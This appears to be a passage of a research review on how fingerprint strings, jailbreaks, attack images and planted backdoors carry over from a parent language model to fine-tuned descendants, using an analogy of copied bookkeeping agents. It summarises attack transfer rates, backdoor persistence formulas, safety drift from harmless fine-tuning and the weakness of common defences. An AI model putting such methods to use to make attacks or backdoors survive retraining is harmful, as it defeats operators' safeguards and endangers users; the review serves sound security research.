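In 2024, the publishers of a new model called Llama3-V withdrew it after public scrutiny revealed that it derived from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without crediting it. The same year, an anonymous user posted a private model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, cite both cases as reasons developers need to recognise their own models. A developer usually can't inspect a suspect model's weights, because the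 operator only lets people send it messages. Its answers may not reveal its origin either, because fine-tuning changes how a model talks.

A developer can use an optimised string to test whether a suspect model descends from its own. Suppose the developer finds a string that makes its model say the sun rises in the north, keeps the string secret, and later sends it to the suspect model. If the string works only on the developer's model and its descendants, a suspect that answers "north" is probably a descendant. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this fingerprinting because it relies on traits the model already has, and reserves "watermarking" for signals that a developer embeds on purpose.

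The idea came from image recognition. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021) looked for altered images that a classifier and the models derived from it would mislabel in the same way, but that independently trained classifiers would not.

Researchers test a fingerprint by measuring how often a string works on the parent, on its descendants and on unrelated models. These three numbers are needed to calculate the retained share. The results may not apply exactly to attacks. Researchers want fingerprint strings that survive fine-tuning, so these may last longer than an ordinary attacker's strings. Fingerprint strings also force harmless mistakes, which safety training does not teach a model to resist.

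### Decay over 240,000 examples

Jin and colleagues tracked this decay through a long training run, using strings that force wrong answers to 50 common-sense questions. They had built the strings from fragments of words and left out the key word of each wrong answer, so that the strings would contain little meaning an unrelated model could follow. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a general instruction dataset with a low-rank method and tested the strings at successive checkpoints. To change the weights a lot, they trained as many layers as possible and used a high learning rate, which makes each step larger.

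Of the 50 strings, 48 (96%) worked at the start and 31 (62%) worked after only 800 training examples. The decline slowed after about 40,000 examples, and the lowest count at any checkpoint in the run of 240,000 was 12 (24%). At most two (4%) worked on any unrelated model.

The retained share was therefore (62 − 4) ÷ (96 − 4), or about 0.63, after 800 examples and about 0.22 at its lowest point. The first 800 examples removed 37% of the strings' original advantage, and the remaining 239,200 removed only another 41%.

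These figures are inexact because Jin and colleagues scored the checkpoints with a crude rule that counted a success whenever the key word appeared in the first sentence of the answer. Under that rule, "The sun rises over the Atlantic Ocean to the north" is a success, although they rejected that answer when they judged responses by hand. They judged the unrelated models' responses by hand to get the 4% figure. If the crude rule had given 10% for those models instead, the retained share at the lowest point would be 0.16.

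### Which curve fits

A pure exponential does not fit the decay. The retained share was 0.63 after 800 examples, which would imply a half-life of 800 × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.63), or about 1,200 examples. After 40,000 examples, or 33 half-lives, less than a billionth of the advantage would remain, but the retained share never fell below 0.22 during the run. Crude scoring can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

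A power law and an exponential with a floor can both pass through the two measurements. If the lowest point came at the end of the run, as assumed in the table, the power law has a scale s of about 77 examples and a steepness b of about 0.19, and the exponential has a floor of 0.22 and a half-life of about 870 examples.

| Training examples | Pure exponential | Power law | Exponential to a floor |
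|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 40,000 | effectively 0 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 240,000 | effectively 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2.4 million | effectively 0 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 24 million | effectively 0 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

At 40,000 examples, the two remaining curves differ by only about four strings out of 50. A different set of 50 strings could easily have given a success rate 10 points higher or lower, and the results come from a single training run.

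The shape of the decline slightly favours the power law. With the floor in the table, the decline would be nearly over by 7,000 examples, but Jin and colleagues report that it slowed only after 40,000. However, a mixture of fragile, durable and permanent strings could also decline this way before levelling off.

Under the power law, halving the remaining advantage would take about 9 million examples in total, while under the curve with a floor, no amount of similar training would halve it. Few bookkeepers are likely to receive millions of examples of further training, so many of these strings would keep working under either curve.

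### Descendants trained by other developers

Their own training run might not be typical, so Jin and colleagues also tried the strings on models that others had made from Llama-2-7B. On seven of these, including Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and medical models, the strings worked 36% to 58% of the time by manual judgement. The retained share was 0.34 to 0.57, higher than at the end of the researchers' own run. They say developers normally fine-tune more gently than they did in that run.

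The official chat version, which Llama's developer Meta trained, gave only 18%. Jin and colleagues suggest that Meta could afford much more intensive fine-tuning than anyone else.

These descendants also used different prompt formats, which alone could have weakened the strings. But the format differences probably explain little of the loss, because changing the format on the unmodified parent never reduced success below 92%.

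Meta made CodeLlama, a programming model, by training Llama 2 on more than 500 billion further tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3's entire original training. After this further training, the strings worked 6% of the time on CodeLlama's instruction-following version, just one string more than on the most susceptible unrelated models.

The strings worked more often on some models that Jin and colleagues do not count as descendants than they did on CodeLlama. They worked 10% of the time on the larger Llama-2-13B, which Meta trained separately. Strings built on Mistral-7B-v0.1 worked 70% of the time on Mistral-7B-v0.2, compared with 14% to 32% on eight fine-tuned descendants of v0.1. Jin and colleagues attribute this to similarities in training, structure or data, which would mean that such similarities can preserve a weakness better than direct descent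 does. But the Mistral result would also make sense if Mistral had started v0.2 from v0.1's weights.

### Strings built to survive training

An attacker can try to make a string more durable. In *SRAF*, Wang and colleagues built some strings on Llama-2-7B alone and others with a joint search over several models or prompt formats. The joint search scores each candidate by the average logarithm of its chance of success across those models or formats. This favours strings that have some chance of working on all of them, so a string with a 30% chance on each of two models scores better than one with a 90% chance on the first and 0.1% on the second.

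The best combination used the parent, a version of the parent pruned to 2.7 billion weights, and two prompt formats. The search included none of the descendants in the table.

| Model tested | Strings built on the parent alone | Strings built jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, the parent | 78% | 98% |
| Vicuna, trained on conversations | 14% | 56% |
| Chinese-language model | 8% | 60% |
| Finance model | 2% | 16% |
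| CodeLlama | 0% | 12% |
| Model trained on preferences with DPO | 34% | 82% |
| Model trained on preferences with PPO | 80% | 96% |
| Unrelated models, average | 0.3% | 3.5% |

On Vicuna, the share of the advantage that survived the same fine-tuning rose from 0.18 to 0.56. An attacker who has the parent model can prepare for other people's fine-tuning by testing strings on a modified version of the parent, without seeing the target.

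Even varying only the prompt format helped. Strings optimised on the parent alone, but in several formats, worked 34% of the time on Vicuna. Wang and colleagues suggest that using several formats forces the search to exploit something more basic in how the model processes a question, but they have not tested this directly.

Strings optimised jointly on the parent and the finance model worked 94% of the time on the finance model but only 4% on CodeLlama. Including one descendant in the search can therefore produce strings that work on that descendant without working better on others.

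Strings of both kinds worked about as well on the model trained with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, as on the parent. That fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes relatively few weights. But reinforcement learning can still weaken strings, since Meta's chat model also went through it and resisted most of Jin and colleagues' strings.

Similarity in weights poorly predicted which relative would help the search. WizardMath's weights were almost identical to the parent's by the measure Wang and colleagues used, but strings built jointly with it worked on fewer than 10% of attempts, on average, across the fine-tuned descendants. The pruned model's similarity was only about 0.6, but strings built with it worked on about 22% of attempts on average.

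This comparison concerns the models used to build strings, so it doesn't directly show which descendants will stay vulnerable. But WizardMath's case suggests that similarity in weights may be an unreliable way to predict this. Its weights are nearly identical to its parent's, yet strings built on the parent alone worked on it only 30% of the time, compared with 78% on the parent. Similarity between representations is a more promising predictor of transfer.

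Joint building also had an advantage in newer model families. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of strings built on the parent alone fell from 62% on the parent to 18% on a coding descendant, while the rate for jointly built strings fell from 92% to 62%. For Ministral-3-8B and a reasoning descendant, the rate fell from 80% to 18% for parent-only strings and from 96% to 68% for jointly built ones. Wang and colleagues did not report how often these strings worked on unrelated models, so their retained shares are unknown.

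They also applied the joint search to Jin and colleagues' method, which raised success on CodeLlama from 20% to 44%. The earlier 6% therefore looks less like a general result. The two teams tested different versions of CodeLlama and built their strings separately, and either difference could explain the gap between 6% and 20%. Still, strings can apparently be built to work even after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

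Removing parts of a model can stop these strings more effectively than training it. When Wang and colleagues removed 10% of a model's structure using one method for finding the important parts, the jointly built strings worked only 14% of the time. Some harsher pruning methods stopped almost all of the strings. Pruning can also damage the model's abilities.

### Why some strings last

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning rarely changes the model's response to these strings directly. In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) deliberately build strings from text to which the model assigns extremely low probability, and ordinary training data contains almost nothing like them. Fine-tuning can still change the response indirectly, because the same weights process ordinary text, but Tsai and colleagues argue that these indirect effects mostly cancel out.

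They derive a limit on how much one training step can change the logarithm of the probability of the string's intended response. Leaving out terms that are negligible for small steps, it is:

change ≤ η × L² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ n)]

η is the learning rate, L caps how strongly any one example can pull on the weights, ρ is the share of training prompts as unusual as the string, n is the number of examples in the step, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The first term in the brackets covers unusual training prompts, and the second ordinary ones.

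Suppose a step uses 128 examples, none of them unusual, and δ is 5%. The expression in brackets is then about 0.24, so the step could still change the response by about a quarter of the maximum possible. This guarantee is fairly weak, and it covers only one step. Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and small changes may add up. Tsai and colleagues also assume that the pulls from ordinary examples average out to about zero, which is close to assuming the result.

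Their experiments give better support. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three datasets in succession and tested four sets of strings after each stage.

| Stage | Ordinary search | Unusual strings, parent only | Unusual strings, parent and one or two relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| After conversations | 20% | 88% | 100% |
| After general tasks | 0% | 75% | 100% |
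| After a second instruction set | 0% | 62.5% | 100% |

The last column combines the strings built with one relative and those built with two, because the results were the same. The percentages in the third column match a set of eight strings in which one stopped working at each stage. Eight strings are too few to determine the shape of a curve, but they show continued decline under ordinary training. The relatives used to build the most durable strings had been fine-tuned differently from the three tested stages.

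Tsai and colleagues also tried making the strings look more natural, so that filters would be less likely to catch them. The success rate after fine-tuning fell from 100% to 80% with a mild preference for natural text and to 60% with a stronger one, while the rate on the unmodified parent remained at 80% to 90%. Each test used about ten strings, so this is modest evidence that unusual strings last longer.

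But unusualness alone can't be enough to preserve a string's effect, because Jin and colleagues' strings also look like gibberish and lost more than a third of their advantage after 800 examples. Two things may partly explain the difference between the two results. Jin and colleagues used a higher learning rate, and Tsai and colleagues ran the search 20 times and discarded strings that did not succeed repeatedly.

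The success rate of even the most durable strings varied from 20% to 100% across nine public descendants of Llama-2-7B. It was lowest on the medical model Meditron and among the highest on a Japanese model. None of the strings worked on any of five unrelated models. They worked 60% of the time on Meta's official chat model, compared with 18% for Jin and colleagues' strings, so that model's heavy training had not entirely removed the inherited weakness.

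### Newer parents and easier targets

More recent results show that how much effect a string keeps after further training depends heavily on what it has to do. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, built strings that only had to change the answer to a multiple-choice question from one letter to another. They used 20 strings for each of four parents and tested them on 9 to 16 descendants of each parent. The retained shares below are calculated from their averages.

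| Parent | Success on parent | Average on descendants | Average on unrelated models | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 68% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 90% | 67% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 45% | 29% | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 60% | 43% | 16% | 0.61 |

The unrelated baseline is high partly because a model guessing among four letters would pick the chosen letter a quarter of the time. Even after correcting for this, roughly half to two-thirds of the advantage remained.

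Wu and colleagues rebuilt Jin and colleagues' strings for Llama-3-8B and Mistral. The average retained share was about 0.24 for Llama-3-8B's descendants and 0.28 for Mistral's, compared with about 0.39 for the eight descendants of Llama-2-7B in the original tests. The loss of effect is therefore not limited to Llama 2, but one decay rate won't fit every model.

A third method, TRAP, makes a model produce an exact number. Its strings worked 92% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B but only 13% on average across that model's nine descendants. They never worked on 15 of Mistral's 16 descendants. An exact number may take several tokens, so small drops in the probability of each one would compound. Changing one letter is much easier. The methods also search for strings differently, so the difficulty of the target may not explain the whole gap.

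Attack success varies widely among descendants of the same parent, which averages hide. TRAP strings built on Qwen3-1.7B-Base worked every time on one descendant trained by reinforcement learning and never on another. They worked 85% of the time on a legal model that had further pretraining, but never on a translation model. The type of training is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

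Training can also create a shared weakness between models that are not copies. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama-2-7B model on 2,472 multiple-choice answers from Mistral-7B-v0.3, without showing it any of the strings. This raised its chance of responding to Mistral's strings more often than a randomly chosen unrelated model from 31% to 88%, counting ties as half. Jin and colleagues' strings did not carry over in the same test. If bookkeeping copies learn from one another's answers, some weaknesses could spread between them even while their weights remain different.

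An operator might try to speed up the decay by training copies against known strings. Wu and colleagues simulated this by training a model to give normal answers to half of the strings. With enough training, those strings stopped working completely. About 40% of the others also stopped working, but only about 17% did when the optimised text was spread through the question instead of grouped at the front. An attacker who keeps some strings secret could therefore still have working ones after the operator has trained against all the ones it knows.

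## Jailbreaks that carry over from a parent model to its descendants

A jailbreak has to overcome safety training, unlike the strings used to identify stolen models. Fine-tuning might therefore stop a jailbreak from working by changing how the model responds to it, or help it by making the model less likely to refuse.

Tan and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks carry over from eight safety-trained chat models to their 40 descendants. For each of 100 harmful requests, the attacker searched for a jailbreak using the parent and then tried it on the descendants. They first posted the work in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

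### How many jailbreaks carried over

Tan and colleagues compared more than a dozen attacks, including GCG, the standard one. They also designed an attack to transfer by using information from other descendants of the same parent. When the target was the mathematics descendant, for example, the attack used only the other four descendants.

For each attack, the table gives the share of requests on which it worked on the parent, the average share on which it worked on both the parent and a descendant, and the conditional transfer calculated from those two shares.

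| Parent | Standard: parent | Standard: both | Conditional transfer | Designed: parent | Designed: both | Conditional transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 87% | 69.6% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 9.4% | 39% | 82% | 62.6% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 12.4% | 36% | 96% | 75.8% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43% | 17.2% | 40% | 100% | 89.0% | 89% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 17.8% | 37% | 92% | 71.0% | 77% |
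| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30.0% | 56% | 100% | 86.2% | 86% |
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 24.4% | 38% | 100% | 67.2% | 67% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72% | 39.6% | 55% | 99% | 85.6% | 86% |

On average, the standard attack transferred on 22% of requests and the designed attack on 76%. The designed attack found about twice as many jailbreaks that worked on the parents, and those jailbreaks were nearly twice as likely to work on a descendant. These two improvements contributed about equally to the gap.

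The conditional figures are only estimates because they combine two sets of results. Both sets used the same collection of requests and the same judge, but Tan and colleagues don't state that the prompts were identical. At least one pair of figures can't come from a single run. An attack that translates requests into other languages worked on 10% of requests on DeepSeek-7B, but its reported transfer success rate on that model's descendants was 17.4%. Transfer requires success on both models, so in a single run the second figure couldn't exceed the first.

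Still, the results for Llama-2-7B look similar on two other collections of harmful requests. Conditional transfer on these was 53% and 45% for the standard attack, and 85% and 88% for the designed attack.

Tan and colleagues also checked their automated judge. Two people read 50 responses that the judge had counted as successes for the designed attack on one Llama-2-7B descendant. The model gave specific harmful content in 37, and engaged with the request but was vague or incomplete in the other 13. At that ratio, counting only specific harmful content as a success would lower the transfer success rate on that descendant from 69% to about 51%. The check didn't cover responses that the judge had counted as failures, so the judge may also have missed some successes.

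Attacks that depend less on the parent's exact weights lost less of their effect. AutoDAN, an automated search that produces more natural text than GCG, kept about 63% of its success rate on average, compared with 46% for GCG. Three generic attacks that don't use the parent's weights, including the one with translated requests, kept 82% to 85%, but they had worked on only 7% to 21% of requests on the parents.

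### How much the kind of training matters

More training did not visibly reduce transfer in these tests. Averaged over the eight parents, the designed attack transferred on 78% of requests for descendants trained on the mathematics dataset, which had about 8,000 examples, and 77% for those trained on the larger programming dataset, which had about 80,000. The averages for the other three datasets were between 73% and 76%.

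The datasets also differed in subject, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. It contrasts with the decay in Jin and colleagues' long training run, but they used different attacks and a high learning rate, while Tan and colleagues made a single pass through each dataset at a rate of 0.00001.

Tan and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of training passes for one descendant of Llama-2-7B, and found no consistent effect on the designed attack. Training the same descendant with a different prompt format raised the transfer success rate only from 69% to 73%. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a set of difficult reasoning problems, the rate was 65%.

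Training with low-rank adapters gave results comparable to full fine-tuning on the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight models, even though the adapters had only about 0.06% as many trainable values as the whole model. This suggests that the number of values trained is a poor guide to how well a copy is protected from its parent's jailbreaks.

Tan and colleagues also trained some descendants with reinforcement learning, after ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions. A separate model, trained to predict people's preferences, scored the answers. The researchers conclude that their attack keeps its advantage across these kinds of training. But the reinforcement learning penalized the model for moving its outputs too far from their starting point, which limited how much the copies could diverge.

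The designed attack also transferred from larger parents, on an average of 59% of requests for Llama-2-70B and 55% for Llama-3-70B when the descendants were trained with adapters. Tan and colleagues don't report the attack's success on these parents, so we can't tell whether it found fewer jailbreaks there or more of them failed to carry over to the descendants. They did not try full fine-tuning at this size and acknowledge that the result might be different.

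An attacker may have a sibling of the target instead of the parent. Tan and colleagues tested this case with the five descendants of Llama-2-7B by building jailbreaks on each one and trying them on the others. They describe the transfer as moderate but consistent. In the bookkeepers' case, someone who steals one experienced copy could therefore use it to prepare attacks on the rest, even without access to the original.

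All of this evidence comes from fairly light training of models released in 2023 and 2024. Each run on a 7-billion-weight model took about 45 minutes on eight processors. None of the descendants was retrained nearly as heavily as CodeLlama. Tan and colleagues did not track individual models through training, so their results can't show which decay curve jailbreaks follow.

### How much of the transfer comes from shared ancestry

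The designed attack also succeeds on descendants of the wrong parent, often at rates above 60%, which makes it much harder to attribute its high transfer to ancestry. The attack may exploit weaknesses that many chat models share, perhaps because their developers trained them to refuse in similar ways.

A rough estimate of how much of an attack's advantage carries over to a descendant depends on how often the attack also works on unrelated models. For Llama-2-7B, the designed attack worked on 87% of requests on the parent and transferred on 69.6%. If it also worked 60% of the time on unrelated models, the retained share of its advantage would be (69.6 − 60) ÷ (87 − 60), or about 0.36. If it worked on them only 30% of the time, the share would be about 0.69.

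Some targets are also much easier to attack than others. AutoDAN succeeded on every request when the researchers ran it directly on DeepSeek-7B's descendants, so an attack from any source might work well on them. A better test of ancestry's effect would compare attacks from different parents on the same descendant.

Tan and colleagues also used GCG to build one set of jailbreak strings jointly on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna, another model from the Llama 2 family, and tried the strings on the descendants of all eight parents. The strings worked for 40% of requests to Llama-2-7B's descendants and for an average of 9% of requests to the other parents' descendants.

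A hand-written jailbreak never worked on Llama-2-7B's descendants, though it worked on 6% to 9% of requests for most other parents' descendants, so Llama-2-7B's descendants were not simply easier targets. Close resemblance between two models did not make up for the lack of a shared parent. The joint strings did worst, at 0.6%, on descendants of Llama-2-13B, a larger model in the same family that was trained separately. Those descendants are harder to attack in general, but a fresh GCG search on them still succeeded on about 30% of requests.

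If we borrow the 9% as a rough unrelated baseline for the standard attack on Llama-2-7B, the retained share is (24.4 − 9) ÷ (45 − 9), or about 0.43. That is within the range of 0.34 to 0.57 for Jin and colleagues' strings on models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning thus seems to remove about half the advantage of two quite different kinds of optimised string, one that forces wrong answers and one that overcomes refusals.

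Ancestry is therefore a major cause of transfer for strings from a standard search. It's unclear how much ancestry adds to the transfer of the designed attack. Replacing half of the bookkeepers with an unrelated model would probably stop most of the strings that an attacker had optimised on the original, but it might do little against an attack that exploits weaknesses common to most models.

### Copied attacks and fresh attacks

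A diverged copy that resists the original's jailbreaks can still be just as easy to attack. To test this, Tan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to each descendant and ran the search directly on it. The averages below cover the descendants of all eight parents.

| Method | Success on parents | Copied from parents to descendants | Run afresh on descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 48.0% | 21.9% | 49.8% |
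| AutoDAN | 59.5% | 37.3% | 60.3% |

On Llama-2-7B, GCG found jailbreak strings that worked for 45% of requests. The same strings worked for 24.4% of requests on the model's fine-tuned descendants, while a new search on those descendants succeeded for 47.4%. Fine-tuning stopped nearly half of the old strings from working, but it left the descendants about as vulnerable to a new search as the parent.

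In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues found much the same with a newer parent model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets with low-rank adapters, then ran three automated attacks on each resulting model. The attacks' average success rate on the original model was 18.8%.

| Fine-tuning data | Average success of fresh attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
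| General instructions | 20.4% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 61.7% |

The small increases in the middle rows may not mean much. The published percentages for each attack are consistent with 80 requests, in which case 2.5 points is only two more successes. Pandey and colleagues also tested the models every 50 training steps with another attack and found that their vulnerability fluctuated without a consistent trend. But none of the four ordinary datasets made the model harder to attack, and the two harmful ones made it much easier.

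How much divergence protects a copy therefore depends on what the attacker has access to. An attacker who has only the original model has to reuse attacks that worked on it, and some of these will fail on the copy. If the attacker steals the copy's weights, they can search for new attacks on it directly, and the divergence doesn't hinder them.

Keeping a descendant's weights secret while letting people query it gives an intermediate level of protection. Knowing the parent helped attackers much more than querying the descendant alone. On the descendants of Llama-2-7B, two established methods that refine a jailbreak through repeated queries succeeded on no more than 5% of requests. Tan and colleagues' attack, which uses knowledge of the parent, had an average success rate of 69.6% without querying the descendant and 79.4% with querying.

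The designed attack, made using only the parent model, often worked better on descendants than a standard search with full access to them. It had a higher success rate than a fresh GCG search on the descendants of all eight parents. It also did better than a fresh AutoDAN search for four parents, but worse for the other four. An operator who tests a copy with one standard search could therefore underestimate the danger from someone who has studied only the original.

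### Attack images and retraining the vision system

Some models read images as well as text, and their separate parts let researchers test whether it matters where the weights change. In the models that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, studied, a vision tower turns an image into numbers and a small projector translates those numbers for the language model, which writes the answer. (This is a different team from the one behind *SRAF*.)

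They built attack images on two models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Some images came from a standard search, and others from a search designed to make them robust to weight changes, without using any real descendant. Then they fine-tuned the models on 3,927 examples meant to improve their handling of unsafe requests. They tried the images with 520 harmful requests, counting a success only if the model produced a preset agreeable phrase and no common refusal phrase. These are the results for the larger model.

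| Parts that further training changed | Standard image | Designed image |
|---|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 43.1% | 93.1% |
| Language model and projector | 46.3% | 92.6% |
| Language model and vision tower | 0% | 89.2% |
| All three | 0% | 86.5% |

The standard image failed completely whenever training had changed the vision tower. When the tower was unchanged, it still converted the image into the same numbers, and the attack often worked even though the language model had changed. Training on fewer than 4,000 examples was enough to stop the attack if it changed the vision tower. Whether the attack would work could not have been predicted from the amount of training since copying.

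The designed image lost little effectiveness in any of these conditions. When Wang and colleagues designed it without preparing it for changes in the weights, its success rate on the fully retrained model fell from 86.5% to 1.9%. The image also depended on a written instruction, and its success rate fell to 17.7% without one.

A second test, which did not depend on a preset phrase, had similar results. The researchers asked the fully retrained 7B model to continue 1,225 pieces of text chosen to provoke toxic writing, and an outside classifier scored the continuations. Without an attack image, 15% had at least one toxic trait. This share fell to 8% with the corresponding standard image and rose to 58% with the designed image.

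Shared ancestry seems to matter more here than it did for Tan and colleagues' designed attack. Wang and colleagues say their images transferred poorly to models with different architectures and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. They give no figures for this, so we can't calculate a retained share. They also tested only two sizes of one model family, with at most 205,000 fine-tuning examples, and note that real developers may use millions.

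The bookkeepers probably don't have parts that match these exactly. Still, if an attack depends on one stage of a mind's processing, experience that changes a different stage may give little protection against it. A copy could learn a great deal about accounting and still read a deceptive invoice exactly as the original did.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

Safety alignment drift is the weakening of a model's refusals by harmless training, and it can happen without an attacker. According to Pandey and colleagues, Qi and colleagues drew attention to it in a 2023 paper, which warned that fine-tuning could compromise a chat model's safety even when its users did not intend it.

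Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model of Qwen2-VL-7B on a general dataset of questions about images. This raised the share of plain harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 0.4% to 45.4%.

This loss of refusals makes it harder to tell how well the attack images transferred. One standard image, which changed each pixel only slightly, had produced the preset phrase on 84.7% of requests with the parent. On the fine-tuned model it did so on only 3.5%, but the model failed to refuse 91% of requests that came with the image. Wang and colleagues attribute most of those failures to the general weakening, but the image may have contributed, because the rate without it was only half as high. Whether the attack appears to have survived fine-tuning therefore depends on whether researchers count preset phrases or failures to refuse.

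Other teams have found smaller effects or none. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, descendants trained on school mathematics kept their refusals almost intact, but the same dataset caused the drift that *RefusalGuard* reports in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training on harmful data did more damage to those two models. Pandey and colleagues also trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and found only small increases in vulnerability after harmless training.

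Training settings may explain part of the disagreement. *When Safety Routing Breaks* lists several explanations from earlier research, including aggressive training settings and a few unusual examples that conflict with the model's safety training. Tan and colleagues trained gently, which could be why their models' refusals remained intact. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the difference between these experiments.

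The choice of training examples matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers chose harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal activity, and found that training on them damaged safety. The paper itself studies when training a model on harmless answers to harmless requests it wrongly refuses also makes it comply with harmful requests.

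The bookkeepers' operators could easily create this situation. Suppose some copies are so cautious that they keep rejecting legitimate refunds. Their operators train them to approve these refunds, and the copies learn to approve suspicious ones as well. Nobody has attacked these copies or given them bad examples, but they may now accept a false invoice that the original would have rejected.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response and depends on a small set of weights, which may explain why it is so easy to disturb. If that is right, a descendant might lose its refusals while otherwise remaining almost unchanged. Pandey and colleagues' models fit this pattern, because even those trained on harmful answers scored about as well as the parent on most tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

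A model can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data suppressed refusals in models that process sound, although the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A copy might therefore pass a test of identifying suspicious invoices but still agree to pay one.

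### Ordinary defences

An operator might want to stop inherited jailbreaks without retraining every copy. Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against their designed attack. These are the average transfer success rates across the descendants of all eight parents.

| Defence | Average transfer success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Filter for improbable text | 76% |
| Examples of refusals in the context | 70% |
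| Standing safety instructions | 70% |
| Examples of refusals in the fine-tuning data | 65% |
| Examples labelled with the user's intent in the fine-tuning data | 60% |
| Training that interrupts harmful responses internally | 59% |

The filter blocks inputs to which the model assigns a very low probability. It made no difference because the designed attack's text was natural enough to pass. The filter would be more useful against jumbled strings, so it may still force attackers to use methods that take more work.

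Standing safety instructions, which the software adds to every conversation, also helped little. They cut transfer by 19 percentage points for descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, but by at most about 8 points for descendants of any other parent. In Peigné and colleagues' simulated laboratory, general safety instructions roughly halved the number of successful attacks. Those attacks were plain messages passed between agents, whereas Tan and colleagues' came from an automated search. An instruction that helps a copy reject strange requests from other agents may not help against an input optimised to overcome refusals.

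The defences that changed the weights did better, but the attack still transferred on more than half of the requests. Two of them added about 1,000 examples to the fine-tuning data, which is small for a dataset of 80,000 but substantial for one of 8,000. More examples might have worked better. Tan and colleagues' own defence, the secret rearrangement of the parent's weights, reduced transfer far more than any of these six.

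## Backdoors planted before the copies were made

An operator can test a copy against known jailbreaks and retrain it if any succeed, but usually doesn't know that a backdoor exists. Suppose someone secretly trained the original bookkeeper to approve any invoice with a certain reference number. Months of processing ordinary invoices will not reveal the flaw in any of the million copies.

Ordinary training won't correct the flaw directly either. If no training example contains the reference number, no copy learns the proper response to it. The hidden behaviour can fade only if training on other material disturbs the weights it depends on.

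### How training on other things affects a backdoor

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use a standard approximation for the effect of one small training step. They measure a backdoor by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the planted response when the trigger is present, so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor.

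A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast a loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training moves each weight a little way against the gradient of the ordinary loss. The effect on the backdoor is then roughly:

change in backdoor loss = −η × (backdoor gradient · ordinary gradient)

Here η is the learning rate. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

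An invented model has two weights, a backdoor gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01. Its planted response starts with a probability of 90%.

| Ordinary gradient | Dot product | Change in backdoor loss | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | −0.03 | 92.7% |
| (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 90% |
| (−1, −1) | −2 − 1 = −3 | +0.03 | 87.3% |

Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor if the dot product is positive and weakens it if the dot product is negative, even though the model never sees the trigger. A single step has little effect, but 100 steps like the one in the last row would cut the probability to about 4.5%.

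In all three models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the dot product for a plain backdoor was negative, and the backdoors faded, as the formula predicted. A backdoor with nothing in common with a copy's later training might still last a long time, because two unrelated lists of billions of numbers usually have a dot product close to zero for their size.

A backdoor's starting strength also affects how well it survives fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues made versions of one backdoored model that differed in strength but had similar gradient alignment, and gave them all the same ordinary fine-tuning. Afterwards the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. A test on the parent could easily miss such a difference, because planted responses with probabilities of 99.99% and 99.9999% both look perfect, even though the second has a loss 100 times lower.

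### Early results that disagreed

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) suggested that backdoors were easy to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning removed them in 500 steps, however long the attacker had spent training them in. Pretraining the same models had taken 400,000 steps.

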